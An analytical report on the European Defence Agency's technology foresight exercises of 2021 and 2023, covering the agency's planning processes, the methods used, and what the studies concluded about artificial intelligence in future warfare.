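# The European Defence Agency's technology foresight on artificial intelligence and other emerging disruptive technologies

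## What is the European Defence Agency's technology foresight for?

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the European Union body through which member states plan military capabilities, run joint defence research and, increasingly, buy equipment together. It is based in Brussels, and all 27 EU countries are members. Technology foresight is a small part of its work. In foresight studies, invited experts imagine how war, society and technology might look 20 years or more ahead, so that planners can consider which research to start now. The two most visible are the Technology Foresight Exercise of 2021 and an assessment of military capabilities beyond 2040, which the agency published in 2023. Both include artificial intelligence (AI). The agency has little power of its own, which limits how much these studies can change.

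### Who directs the agency

The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, set up the agency in 2004. Its statute is *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015). Under Article 2, the agency identifies operational requirements, promotes measures to meet them, helps strengthen the defence industry, takes part in defining a European armaments policy and helps the Council judge whether military capabilities have improved. The article adds that the agency's work is "without prejudice to the competences of Member States in defence matters". This means that governments still decide what their armed forces buy and what research they fund.

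Those governments also run the agency. Their defence ministers make up its Steering Board, which the European Defence Agency says is the only EU agency board to meet at ministerial level. The ministers decide on the annual budget, the three-year work programme and new projects, and the board appoints the chief executive, currently André Denk. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs and security policy, currently Kaja Kallas, is Head of the Agency. The board also meets at the level of senior national officials for armaments, research and capabilities, and several planning documents relevant here went to those officials for approval.

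The agency's own budget is small. In November 2026 ministers gave it €78 million for 2027, 8.7 per cent more than the year before, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* puts the 27 member states' defence spending in 2024 at €343 billion, more than 4,000 times that budget. Joint projects have separate budgets. Under the agency's statute, governments are included in some projects unless they opt out, and join others only if they opt in. Once a project becomes a full programme, each country is responsible for carrying it out. A foresight study can therefore identify a promising line of research, but the work doesn't begin until some ministries agree to pay for it.

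### Foresight, forecasting and disruptive technology

The glossary in the methodology volume of the European Defence Agency's *EDA Technology Foresight Exercise 2021* (2021) distinguishes foresight from forecasting. Foresight covers methods for anticipating, exploring and planning for the long-term future. It assumes that several futures are possible and that present decisions help determine which one happens. Forecasting means estimating the probability of an event, in the technical sense by extrapolating from past data. A forecaster might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a given army will field swarms of autonomous drones by 2035. A foresight group would suppose that the army has them, then ask what must have happened first and what its opponents would now need.

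Foresight is suited to looking this far ahead because there are no data about 2040 and past trends may break. But a foresight study is hard to evaluate because it offers its futures only as possible, so hardly any outcome could prove it wrong. A forecast that gives probabilities is easier to evaluate, since anyone can check whether they turned out badly wrong.

The agency has not always kept foresight separate from prediction. Under the methodology, participants were to forget about predictions, yet they also rated how likely each of their ideas was to come about. The agency's magazine, *European Defence Matters* (2021), introduced the ten scenarios from the exercise as developments that experts thought "very likely to materialise over the next 20 years in Europe". This is a forecast, though one without numbers, and a planner who had read only the magazine would have taken the scenarios for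 predictions.

The agency uses these methods to look for emerging disruptive technologies (EDTs). In the same magazine it defines them as technologies "significantly changing the rules or conduct of conflict within one or two generations". NATO defines emerging technologies as those that will mature between 2020 and 2040, and disruptive technologies as those with a major, perhaps revolutionary, effect on defence. Panagiotis Kikiras, then head of the agency's technology and innovation unit, thought the wording made little difference, because every definition produces much the same list. The agency's own list had about a dozen entries in 2021. It singled out six for their strategic implications: AI, big data analytics, robotics and autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons together with space, new advanced materials, and quantum-based technologies.

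Kikiras was probably right about the lists, but the definitions share a weakness. They sort technologies by an effect that has mostly not happened yet, so listing a technology requires a judgement about the future. Some new technologies only make existing forces better at what they already do. EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the future*, an outside study of EU policy on these technologies, notes that emerging technologies can have sustaining as well as disruptive characteristics.

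### Scanning the present and imagining the future

In 2014 the agency set up a standing activity called Technology Watch and Foresight. It made the activity part of the process that produces its research agenda, so that the people planning the next round of projects would have a systematic view of where technology was going.

The "watch" half scans existing research. Shephard Media's *EDA to enhance technology watch activities* describes a monitoring system built on tools from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, including versions adapted to defence. One of the centre's programs text-mines peer-reviewed publications for weak signals, which are early signs of a development that may become important. A public dashboard shows the publications, patents and EU-funded projects behind each signal, along with the organisations and countries active in the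 field.

The "foresight" half works in the opposite direction, starting from several imagined worlds of 2040 or later. Participants ask what armed forces would need in those worlds, then work back from those needs to technologies, some of which may barely exist yet.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Text mining can only find what researchers have begun to publish, and it cannot show how a change in politics or climate might alter what armies want. Imagination has no such limit, so it can produce ideas that are not feasible. In 2021 the agency combined the two by sending participants a report on weak signals to read in advance, cautioning them to use it for inspiration without letting it settle the discussion beforehand. The exercise's stated goal was to identify the most promising and potentially disruptive technologies for defence. The agency also had the method written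 up as a step-by-step guide so that it could repeat the exercise.

### The planning chain

Foresight is meant to feed a series of planning documents that lead from broad military needs to particular projects. The chain begins with the Capability Development Plan (CDP), a periodic assessment that the agency has produced since 2008 and from which member states agree common priorities. The European Defence Agency's *Enhancing EU Military Capabilities Beyond 2040* (2023) sets out its four inputs, all of which member states validate:

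- Shortfalls: the EU Military Committee, with the EU Military Staff, compares what the Union's common security and defence policy requires with the forces that governments declare they have.
- Lessons from operations: the same two bodies draw on recent military experience in the field.
- Medium-term cooperation plans: the agency looks through national plans and a shared database for activities that countries could undertake together, in the latest round between 2023 and 2040.
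- Strand B: the long-term input looks 20 years or more ahead, and links expected technology to future operating conditions to arrive at capability requirements and research needs.

The Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA) covers the research that would help armed forces develop the capabilities set out in the CDP. The European Defence Agency has described OSRA as combining a "technology push", in which researchers propose what looks promising, with a "capability pull", in which military requirements determine what to look for.

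The push comes from the Capability Technology Groups (CapTechs), networks of experts from government, industry and universities. Each CapTech covers one technical field, such as radar, naval systems or simulation, and has its own research agenda. OSRA matches those agendas against the CDP and sorts the result into Technology Building Blocks (TBBs), each a defined research area with a roadmap and project ideas. According to the European Defence Agency's *Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA)* (2019), each TBB records the gap in existing technology, its relevance to defence, its maturity and any related projects. For example, the information CapTech has a TBB called "Information Process Enhancement by using AI and Big Data".

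Key Strategic Activities (KSAs) cover the industrial side. They are the technologies, skills and manufacturing capacities that the agency considers important to Europe's strategic autonomy, meaning its ability to act without depending on suppliers elsewhere.

Strategic Context Cases (SCCs) bring these strands together. According to a European Defence Agency (2019) fact sheet, each one covers an agreed capability priority and sets out current gaps, challenges and possible joint activities. For air-to-air refuelling, for instance, the long-term suggestion was to develop automated or autonomous systems. In 2025 the aerial systems CapTech completed the first phase of a project on automatic refuelling, with flight tests in Spain and Germany. The project fits the suggestion, though that does not show that the suggestion led to it. For the current priorities, national experts and planners write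 Priority Implementation Roadmaps to turn priorities into projects, according to the agency's annual report.

Foresight officially feeds into this chain at several points. In a news item, *EDA's Technology Foresight Exercise delivers first results*, the European Defence Agency said the 2021 findings would inform the next CDP review, particularly Strand B. They would also inform later updates of OSRA and the KSAs, and the preparation of the Strategic Compass, the EU's overall security and defence strategy. The methodology volume adds the research agendas of the CapTechs. Neither list includes the SCCs. Foresight findings can still reach them indirectly, because an SCC starts from a CDP priority, lists related research from OSRA and refers to relevant KSAs. By then, however, other people have selected and reworded the material at least once.

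The organisers of the 2021 foresight exercise took scenarios and technology themes from Strand B and promised to contribute their conclusions to it in return. This keeps the two consistent, but makes it harder to tell whether an idea in a later Strand B document came from the exercise or was already in Strand B.

As a contractor, the Spanish defence engineering company Isdefe wrote the published reports on the 2021 exercise and the 2023 assessment. Both reports carry a notice that they do not express the agency's official views. They are advice to planners, and an idea becomes an agreed priority only when member states adopt it.

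### From the 2018 priorities to the present

The Technology Foresight Exercise, which ran through 2021, cannot have shaped the plans that national directors approved before it, in 2018 and 2019. The capability directors endorsed a revised Capability Development Plan (CDP) with 11 priorities in June 2018, and the research directors approved 139 Technology Building Blocks (TBBs) that December. On 27 June 2019, the capability directors endorsed the first edition of the Strategic Context Cases (SCCs), one for each priority.

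Its influence could show in two later steps, the revision of the CDP that member states launched in 2022 and the OSRA update of 2025. The long-term assessment for the CDP revision appeared in September 2023, and its sources included the agency's own foresight on future technologies. The European Defence Agency's *The 2023 EU Capability Development Priorities* (2023) records that defence ministers approved 22 new priorities on 14 November 2023. These priorities reflect lessons from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so ideas about 2040 had to be weighed against evidence from the battlefield. The agency carried out the OSRA update to match joint research with long-term operational needs.

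The European Defence Agency's foresight can directly steer only a small share of European defence research. According to its annual report for 2025, published in 2026, the agency runs 15 CapTechs, up from 12 in 2019. At the end of 2025 it had 52 research and technology projects under way and another 82 under negotiation, worth €788 million in total. Those under negotiation account for €490 million, which leaves about €298 million for those under way. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly €17 billion that member states expected to spend on defence research and development in 2025 alone. The foresight's wider influence depends on whether ministries use the shared priorities in their national planning, and on the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research and development, which also uses the CDP priorities as a baseline.

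The agency is growing, mostly in areas with a shorter time horizon than foresight. It supports joint research and capability development, gathers orders for joint procurement and represents defence ministries in EU policymaking. In May 2026 ministers backed a plan to strengthen it over three years, beginning with innovation, field experiments with equipment, and procurement. The European Defence Agency (2026) listed five lines of action. Long-term foresight is not one of them, though it would fit under the ones for research and capability development. Denk stressed that the plan kept member states "firmly in the driving seat".

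EU leaders have asked those states to be ready to defend themselves by 2030, a decade before the futures in the foresight studies begin. But the agency's latest review of national defence plans, which ministers approved in November 2026, points to the need to plan beyond 2030, Nordic Defence Sector reported.

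## How were the imagined futures produced?

The agency launched the Technology Foresight Exercise in January 2021 and ran its events online because of the pandemic. Its research directorate led the work, while Isdefe advised on the method and organised the events. They set out to gather as many ideas about 2040 as possible, select a few, and work backwards from those to the research Europe might need now.

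### Reviewing past predictions

Participants began by looking at how earlier predictions had turned out. The CapTechs judged whether each technology theme, a group of related technologies from the 2017 work on Strand B, would still matter after 2040. Participants could also fill in two online surveys, whose questions are in the European Defence Agency's *EDA Technology Foresight Exercise 2021 Methodology* (2021).

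One survey covered the 22 research priorities in the agency's 2007 research and technology strategy. Experts picked the priorities they wanted to assess, ideally no more than two or three. For each, they were asked whether the technology had developed as planned, faster or slower, whether it had been the right investment at the time, and whether armed forces had used it as foreseen. They could also name the priorities they would have chosen with hindsight.

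The 2007 list includes uncrewed vehicles on land and at sea, radio technologies, explosives and power supplies, but it does not include AI by name. The nearest entry is command-and-control technology, which covered data mining and image analysis. By 2021 AI was on the agency's short list of technologies with strategic implications. Reviewing the old list is worthwhile because it could show whether the planners of 2007 had missed AI or filed it under other headings. The agency promised to share the anonymised answers with participants, but the methodology volume contains only the questions. Another weakness is that experts probably chose fields they worked in, so they had little reason to answer that a field no longer deserved research money.

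The other survey used science-fiction films, mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s, to bring out habits of thought that make predictions go wrong. *Mad Max* (1979) imagines a near future short of oil. The organisers pointed out that its makers had projected the 1973 oil crisis forward and ignored solar power, which was already under development. They then asked which of today's problems people tend to project in the same way. Another question contrasted the connected smart house of *Demon Seed* (1977), a good guess, with the wall-mounted fax machines of *Back to the Future Part II* (1989). The survey also used a more recent film, *Gravity* (2013), to introduce the Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from one destroyed satellite wrecks others, and asked participants for similar domino effects.

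Films are a poor sample for learning how often predictions come true, because people remember the ones with accurate predictions. Using films as a warm-up is easier to defend, and the *Mad Max* question was a good one to ask during a pandemic.

### Weak signals and invented worlds

Participants also received two reports to read in advance. One was a list of weak signals from the Joint Research Centre's text mining. The Croatian officer Mladen Viher (2021), who reviewed the exercise for the journal *Strategos*, writes that the list had 28 of the 75 signals in the centre's 2020 report. The organisers picked those that looked most promising for defence, and warned that some might never lead to an innovation. The centre identified 256 signals in its first report and 93 in its 2021 edition, so an exercise held in another year would have started from different material.

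The other report came from 14 "futures tellers", whose fields ranged from medicine and climate to military operations, philosophy and science fiction. *EDA Technology Foresight Exercise 2021 Welcome to The Futures* (Latty, Wendling and colleagues, 2021) explains that each contributed ideas from their own field, and that the group combined these into eight futures. They wrote four as short stories: "TechUtopia", "Business as usual?", "Darwinian Games" and "Humanity vs. The Hungry Beast". The other four appear as notes. Like the weak signals, the stories were meant only as inspiration.

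The futures tellers then stayed on for the rest of the exercise. Some joined a "red team" that challenged other people's ideas, and some acted as "shapers" who helped develop them. They also advised on which scenarios to take forward, and the plan was for them to see the draft results. This gave the exercise continuity, but it also meant that the people who wrote the starting material took part in the criticism, selection and review, so the results are not an independent check on the stories.

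### Collecting ideas

The first event ran from 17 to 25 May 2021. Experts contributed whenever they had time on Viima, a commercial online whiteboard, and met by video three times to stay coordinated. The organisers had already posted some example ideas. A new idea needed only a title and a short description, but its author could add what might drive it, what was uncertain, when it might take off and what unintended consequences it could have. Other participants commented on the idea or gave it a thumbs-up, and moderators worked the comments into the description.

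More than 160 experts took part, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA Technology Foresight Exercise 2021 1st Event Results* (2021). They came from 20 member states, Switzerland and Norway, and from international bodies, industry, universities and research centres. The agency's announcement, *EDA holds Technology Foresight Exercise* (2021), gave the same figure five days before the event opened, so it may count registrations rather than active contributors. Viher reports 97 ideas, 632 comments and 434 likes. If all 160 were active, that is an average of about four comments and fewer than three likes each over more than a week.

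Participants rated ideas on four criteria:

- how much the idea would affect Europe in 2040 and beyond
- how much it would affect defence
- how likely it was to come about
- how unusual it was compared with the other ideas

Viima showed participants an idea's average rating only after they had rated it themselves. This made it harder to copy the majority, though participants could change their ratings afterwards.

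Viher lists the ideas rated highest and lowest on each criterion, which shows differences that a single overall score would have hidden. Mind-reading techniques were among the most liked ideas, and using stories as weapons was among the most relevant to the EU's future, but both were rated among the least likely.

The ideas rated most certain included cybersecurity shocks, new variants of COVID-19, ageing Western populations and deepfakes. All were already under way in 2021, so they were safe judgements but of limited help in planning for 2040. The prominence of COVID-19 is an example of the problem raised in the *Mad Max* question.

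Some of the popular ideas also resemble ones in the preparatory material. The Kessler syndrome, which appeared in the film survey, and the Arctic as a new theatre of operations, which features in "Humanity vs. The Hungry Beast", were among those that attracted the most interest. One of the most-liked ideas was that the future might be predictable with certainty, and one of the futures tellers' shorter notes describes a world in which scientists discover that nothing is random. Experts might well have thought of all three anyway, but the material probably steered them somewhat, although it was only meant to inspire them.

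The official summary of the first event gives 97 ideas, then refers to "the resulting 92 ideas" in the next paragraph without explaining the difference. Moderators may have merged or dropped five. The European Defence Agency's *EDA Technology Foresight Exercise 2021 Final Results* (2021) repeats both numbers but places the event in July. May is almost certainly right, since the announcement, the first-event summary and Viher's review all give the same dates, and the later events continued into the summer.

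### Working back from 2040

After the event, the organisers grouped the ideas by subject and turned them into "future snapshots". Each snapshot was a form that recorded the main drivers and uncertainties, the combined ratings, and the related CapTechs and Strand B factors. The organisers published 14 key developments and chose ten scenarios for further work.

The methodology volume describes a common way of building scenarios. Planners choose two important uncertainties, imagine both extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. For example, they might combine cheap or expensive energy with a united or divided Europe. The four stories contradict each other, so planners can check whether a research programme would be worth having in all of them.

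The ten published scenarios, by contrast, each give a single picture of one subject in 2040, such as space, bioweapons or misinformation. All ten could come true together, so they are closer to parts of one future than to ten alternative futures. This is a loss for an exercise that began with the principle that several futures are possible.

At the second event each scenario had its own board, and the experts worked through it in futures-backwards order:

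1. For six days they described 2040. Which technologies made the scenario possible, and what did they do to defence?
2. For five or six days they discussed what must have happened by 2030 for that future to arrive.
3. They then proposed what to do in 2021, and linked their ideas to TBBs and to the CapTechs' research agendas.

Starting from a need can reveal gaps that a scan of existing research would miss, but people can find a plausible path to almost any future once they have agreed to assume it. The organisers invited experts to give reasons why a scenario might be out of reach, but asked them to wait until the later rounds.

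The accounts also differ on the intermediate dates. The design in the methodology volume has two, 2025 and 2035, to keep the first and last jumps in time short. The same volume's description of the event has only 2030. The final summary gives 2025 and 2035 again, but adds that 2030 alone might be enough for some subjects. The experts probably worked with 2030, since the description of the event includes how long they spent on it.

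In the third event, experts received an online questionnaire laid out as a matrix, with the main trends from one scenario set against those from related scenarios. They ticked a cell wherever they saw a link and could add a reason. The organisers expected this to take half an hour.

The organisers displayed the ideas on interactive network maps made with a program called Kumu. Each idea was a box on a timeline from 2021 to 2040. Participants could click on a box to read the discussion behind it and follow its connections up to four steps away. Other maps connected the ideas to TBBs, CapTechs and the CDP technology themes. The organisers used the links to pick out trends that cut across several scenarios.

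A tick is weak evidence, though, because it can mean either that one technology is impossible without another or that the two merely have something in common. Broad ideas will therefore have more links than specific ones, whether or not they matter more.

### Following the software-based battlefield

The idea of a software-based battlefield can be partly traced through these stages. It appears in the results of the May event, under the heading "The evolution of the battlefield". By 2040, according to that entry, AI and faster networks would speed up conflict, and forces would depend on working software to carry out their missions. The entry also covers swarms of autonomous systems and quantum sensors.

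The idea became a scenario even though it does not appear under that name in any of the lists of top-rated ideas that Viher reproduces. The organisers chose scenarios for their usefulness to the exercise, so a high rating was not essential.

The scenario changed as it was developed. Quantum sensing moved to a separate scenario on mapping the battlefield in real time, and the description no longer included the swarms. It now included a claim that the platform (the aircraft, ship or vehicle) would be less important than the software. This is a much stronger claim than that software is essential. A fighter aircraft with excellent software but too little range still can't reach its target. The European Defence Agency gives no argument for this claim in the final summary.

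At the second event, experts had to work out what must be in place by 2030, and what to start in 2021, for software to matter this much. At the third, they compared the scenario's trends with those of the other scenarios. The published description of this work is two short paragraphs, with no milestones, links to TBBs or objections from the red team. The summary includes one network map as an example of the format. Most of the backwards reasoning, which was meant to turn a picture of 2040 into research advice, has not been published.

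### The 2023 method: two fictional conflicts

The agency used a more conventional method for its long-term assessment of 2023, with support from Isdefe throughout. The research institute RAND Europe had been the contractor for the previous round. *Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond*, by Kepe, Black and colleagues, summarises RAND's findings.

The work began with a review of official foresight studies from member states, NATO and the agency. The analysts used these to identify the main climate, demographic, economic, political, security and technological factors likely to shape the world after 2040. According to the Future Forces Forum's *Beyond 2040*, the agency's technology foresight also helped them judge how technology would affect military capabilities.

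They then wrote two scenarios quite different from those of 2021. Each described a fictional conflict in the 2040s, with invented allies, adversaries and non-state groups on a realistic but imaginary map. The events covered every level of conflict and required every type of military capability. The European Defence Agency required the scenarios to be credible and realistic.

Finally, experts worked through the two conflicts in two tabletop exercises. They assessed how technology would affect the fighting, which standard military tasks would become more important, and how the capabilities needed for them would change. The participants were capability planners, technology experts and foresight analysts from member states, EU military bodies, the agency and NATO.

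A tabletop exercise lets participants see which military capabilities depend on others and which are in short supply. In a simulated conflict, for example, an army has to detect a missile before it can shoot it down, and it needs fuel and communications throughout. An online whiteboard doesn't show these constraints, so 97 ideas can all be treated as important. The military planners who took part were also the kind of people who would later use the results.

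The 2023 exercise drew on a narrower range of views than the 2021 one, whose first event was open to anyone with relevant expertise who registered in time, including people from companies and universities. The 2023 participants all came from governments, EU bodies or NATO, and their starting material was also official. If ministries and NATO share a mistaken assumption, people reviewing their studies will find agreement and may mistake it for confirmation. The exercise also used only two imagined conflicts, so a capability could look unimportant because neither story needed it, or indispensable because it decided both. The published report doesn't describe how the conflicts unfolded or any disagreements between the players, so it is hard to judge how much the findings depend on the stories.

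### How well did the methods work?

The methodology volume reports that in 2021, working online at their own pace suited participants when they were collecting ideas but worked less well when they had to narrow them down. Fewer participants rated ideas than posted or reviewed them. The ratings were meant to help organisers sort the ideas, but an average from a few volunteers may not represent the group.

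Running several scenarios made the replies difficult to manage, and the organisers advised limiting the number. The timescales distracted some participants, who presumably argued about dates instead of discussing causes. Engagement was lowest in the third event, which took place in the summer and demanded more effort and expertise. In that event, experts connected ideas across scenarios, which was the part of the exercise closest to research planning.

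An open call for ideas produced subjects as varied as biotechnology, space law and disinformation, and the people who proposed them were not always the specialists needed to work out the details. The organisers suggested recruiting experts for particular scenarios, merging the second and third events, and meeting in person when possible, all of which would help. Five scenarios with the right specialists for each would probably have produced better research advice than the ten did.

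At the end, the organisers asked participants whether future exercises should use more quantitative methods, such as prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract is an estimate of the event's probability. The lessons in the methodology volume do not include an answer to the organisers' question.

The Joint Research Centre's *Technology Foresight watch at PolyFutures* (2026) repeats the usual defence that foresight does not aim to predict, which is fair for the stories. Nobody should mark down "Darwinian Games" because its gene-editing communes fail to appear, and a prediction market on events in 2040 would tie up traders' money for nearly two decades.

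The reply is weaker when an exercise is used to choose between technologies. A ministry that funds one line of research over another is acting on a view of what is likely, even if no one writes it down. The 2021 participants were already rating likelihood, so it would have taken little more effort to attach rough probabilities to some of the milestones for 2025 or 2030 and check them later. Other EU foresight has used probability in a limited way. In the Joint Research Centre's *A technology foresight exercise to support further EU policy developments*, participants narrowed 46 space and defence technologies to four that combined high impact with a high probability that the EU would come to depend on others for them.

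Outsiders can't make that check now, because too little of the 2021 material is public. In September 2021 the European Defence Agency promised a report on the final outcome by the end of the year. It instead published an executive summary, which refers readers to an annex for the full list of ideas but does not include the annex. The individual ratings, the survey answers and most of the network maps are also missing. The copyright page has a notice that the information is "not to be openly published by no means", although anyone can download the document from the agency's website.

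Isdefe helped run the 2021 study and wrote both the description of its method and the list of the method's shortcomings, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The agency does not officially back the conclusions of the 2021 and 2023 studies, so they rest mainly on the quality of the experts' reasoning, which is the part of the studies it has published least of.

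## What did the studies conclude about artificial intelligence?

Both studies mention AI often, but usually as part of something else, such as a drone, a command system or a disinformation campaign. The boldest ideas about AI are in the 2021 short fiction, and few of them reappear in the ten scenarios or the 2023 assessment.

### AI in the imagined futures

Latty and colleagues, the futures tellers of 2021, gave AI its largest role in "TechUtopia". Nuclear fusion and quantum computing arrive early in this future, and AI running on quantum computers designs treatments for every known disease. Algorithms decide what resources each person receives, and in most countries they have replaced politicians. People still vote, but they choose between algorithms with different political outlooks. Dissidents object that nobody can see how the models work and that a machine cannot take legal responsibility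 for its decisions. There is also an AI guru, and a new religion whose followers believe that people can be truly happy only outside the solar system. Money for the journey "strangely" always turns up, which may be a hint that an AI is steering the funding, but Latty and colleagues do not develop the idea.

In "Business as usual?", a weak and divided EU faces hostile powers. No country has a decisive lead in AI weapons, so governments comply better with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, and with a fictional treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Armies program their machines to disable human soldiers rather than kill them. AI detects secret nuclear programmes early enough to make disarmament enforceable. Manipulators use AI to make fake videos of real people that even experts cannot tell from genuine ones, and these videos change election results and share prices.

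In "Humanity vs. The Hungry Beast", supercomputers have become cheap enough for everyone to train and run large AI systems, which spread from finance and transport to education and elderly care. The data centres need so much energy, water and minerals that they worsen climate change. Their owners move them towards the poles to save on cooling, angry communities attack them, and the companies post armed guards. The fourth main future, "Darwinian Games", concerns gene editing, not AI.

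One of the shorter futures, "Future Corp.", is the darkest about AI. Technology companies merge in secret and become the de facto government of the Americas and much of Africa. People come to see AI as infallible and eternal, and a religion forms around it. European pilots and soldiers rely on AI advice in combat until the advice goes wrong, for reasons nobody understands. AI systems also make strategic decisions, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

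In both "Future Corp." and "Business as usual?", many countries have AI weapons and none dominates, but respect for humanitarian law declines in one and improves in the other. Similarly, in "TechUtopia", "benign powers" have a decisive advantage in AI weapons and use it to subdue aggressors, whereas in another short future, "No free will", an unscrupulous power has that advantage and puts the whole world under surveillance.

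A balance of power might encourage restraint, as in "Business as usual?", but it could as easily lead to an arms race. None of the ten published scenarios explains what determines the outcome. The answer matters to defence planners because it affects whether Europe should seek a lead in AI weapons or an agreement to limit them.

### The ten scenarios and the concerns behind them

None of the ten scenarios is about AI alone, but four depend heavily on it. These cover the software-based battlefield, unmanned platforms, human-machine teaming and misinformation. The other six are mainly about space, extended reality, bioweapons, cognitively enhanced soldiers, real-time mapping with quantum sensors, and the effects of the environment on energy and conflict. In the European Defence Agency's final summary, only three scenario descriptions mention AI by name, for extended reality, enhanced soldiers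 and human-machine teaming.

The software-based battlefield is mostly about reliability. Software must keep systems stable on many kinds of platform, and process and store the data a mission needs. Armies would want this with or without AI. The published description does not address the harder problem of how to check the reliability of software that has learned its behaviour from data.

The scenario on unmanned platforms deals more with defence ministries than with combat. Once most vehicles carry no crew, designers can leave out the space and life-support systems that people need, and ministries can spend the money saved on something else. Ministries would also have to change their doctrine, purchasing and logistics. This is useful advice because buying rules take years to change. The scenario leaves out the people whom unmanned forces still need, such as remote operators and maintenance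 crews.

The summary lists four trends in human-machine teaming: hybrid decision-making, AI support, interfaces between people and machines, and an advanced combat suit. It does not explain them, but it mentions that forces would need better cyber protection, new training and different tactics.

In the misinformation scenario, false information is a preferred weapon by 2040, used on a scale that governments struggle to counter. The participants linked this to the growth of conflict as a business and to the difficulty of regulation. The description does not mention AI, although synthetic video was central to the same problem in "Business as usual?". That story was largely right, but convincing fake videos of real people were already common by the mid-2020s, earlier than the story placed them.

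The most serious concerns about AI come from the first event, under the heading "The many challenges of autonomy". Participants expected operations to become so complex that soldiers would increasingly depend on solutions proposed by AI. Soldiers would then lose the ability to think critically, and their decisions would no longer rest on human moral judgement. This is a good objection to the common assurance that a human will always make the final decision, because an officer with 20 seconds to approve a target and no independent way to check it can do little more than accept the AI's proposal.

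Participants also listed among the unsolved problems how to build autonomous weapons that comply with humanitarian law and are certified as robust. They wanted software developers to design "ethically sensitive" machine learning, but the summary does not explain what that would involve.

Another concern was cascading failure, in which one fault sets off others across a network. The summary cites it as a reason why attacks by swarms of linked systems could be so effective. Europe's own forces would have the same weakness if they depended on shared software, but the summary does not develop this point.

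Of the 14 headings from the first event, only "The pervasiveness of cyber and AI" mentions AI. The text below it describes a contested cyberspace, electronic warfare and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but not AI, so the summary has no general account of what participants expected AI to become. The part about AI may have been lost in editing.

### The 2023 assessment

The assessment of capabilities beyond 2040 identifies seven long-term trends:

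- a contest for "cognitive superiority", which means understanding events faster than the enemy and prevailing in the dispute over what is true
- connections between forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace
- layered defences against missiles, hypersonic weapons and drone swarms
- control of the electromagnetic spectrum, which radio and radar depend on
- higher and more varied demand for energy on the battlefield
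- greater reliance on space
- the coexistence of analogue and digital equipment and habits of mind

The assessment also covers nine emerging disruptive technologies: the internet of things, AI, biotechnology and human enhancement, robotics and autonomous systems, advanced materials, hypersonic weapons, new space technologies, quantum technologies and blockchain. Each technology, including AI, has one page.

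On the AI page of the European Defence Agency's report, Isdefe expected AI to take over parts of military decision-making. Armed forces would use it to steer vehicles, find weaknesses in computer networks, plan maintenance, translate, analyse intelligence and identify fake news. It might also help a state locate an opponent's strategic weapons, which could destabilise nuclear deterrence. A government that can no longer hide its missiles has more reason to fire them early in a crisis.

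The page on autonomous systems also lists surveillance, transport of cargo and people, medical care and electronic warfare. Machines do not tire or panic, and using them in combat puts fewer soldiers at risk. Isdefe thought the main challenge, apart from the technology itself, was deciding how much autonomy to allow. A human could be "in the loop", and have to approve each attack, or "on the loop", and supervise with the ability to intervene. Isdefe did not choose between these options, and called for more analysis and for legislation.

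The assessment states that AI must complement human action and not replace it. Yet a later chapter describes AI coordinating sensors and automated weapons to engage threats "without human intervention". These positions are compatible if the target is an incoming hypersonic missile, because a person would have almost no time to decide, but they are much harder to reconcile if the targets are people. The assessment does not make this distinction, so a planner could use it to support very different weapons.

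Isdefe found that adequate standards for checking AI systems were lacking, and recommended better simulation and certification policies. An AI system is hard to test because it may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, and its behaviour can change as it learns. A successful trial is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for an ordinary machine. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper that defence ministries approved in December 2024, covers related problems.

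The advice on trust is less clear. Isdefe warned against overwhelming reliance on autonomous systems and wanted forces to remain able to operate in degraded conditions. It also wanted armed forces to develop tools that would help them build trust in automation. Both aims are reasonable, but they can conflict. Soldiers need to trust a system as much as its performance justifies, and a programme designed to build trust could easily lead them to trust it more than that.

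Kepe and colleagues had already raised the subject of over-reliance in their study of 2035 and beyond for the 2018 revision of the CDP. They considered the widespread use of AI among the developments likely to be "game-changing" for society, and warned that continuous progress might persuade the public and decision-makers that technology could solve every problem. They were concerned about political attitudes, while the 2023 warning is about forces that cannot fight without their machines.

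The 2018 study acknowledged ethical and legal concerns but left them out of its analysis. It assumed that armed forces would meet its requirements within the law and ethics of the time. In 2023 Isdefe treated the use of robots throughout the process of attacking a target as a critical ethical problem. This is an improvement, although Isdefe left most of the work of solving the problem to others.

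### How the conclusions compare with AI in late 2026

Many of the uses that the 2023 assessment describes for 2040 already exist. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes AI tools that process satellite images, analyse drone footage, detect cyber threats and support logistics, and cites the war in Ukraine as an example of AI's military use. The assessment's analysts chose the right uses, but this was fairly easy because armies were already trying several of them in 2023.

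Neither study clearly foresaw general-purpose models, which can write software, interpret images, translate and plan within a single system. The large AI systems in "Humanity vs. The Hungry Beast" come closest, since they reach every part of society, but the story is about what they consume, not what they can do. The omission is more surprising in the 2023 assessment, which Isdefe completed about ten months after ChatGPT's release. The assessment does not mention language models or generative AI. It does predict that AI will understand language, answer hostile propaganda automatically and write reports for decision-makers. Language models do all of these things, but the assessment presents them as separate military applications.

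If each use needs its own AI system, a ministry can fund them one at a time and test each for its own purpose. But when one model supports intelligence, logistics and cyber defence, a flaw in it can affect all three. The ministry may also depend on a few companies for the model, so it has to plan for supply as well as research.

Both studies describe AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, only in outline. In both, "autonomy" usually refers to vehicles and weapons. The main exception is the 2023 passage on automating cyber activities, where the analysts expected AI to work faster than human operators and handle complex, data-intensive work better. They did not consider what would happen if such an agent had access to a ministry's networks and misunderstood its instructions.

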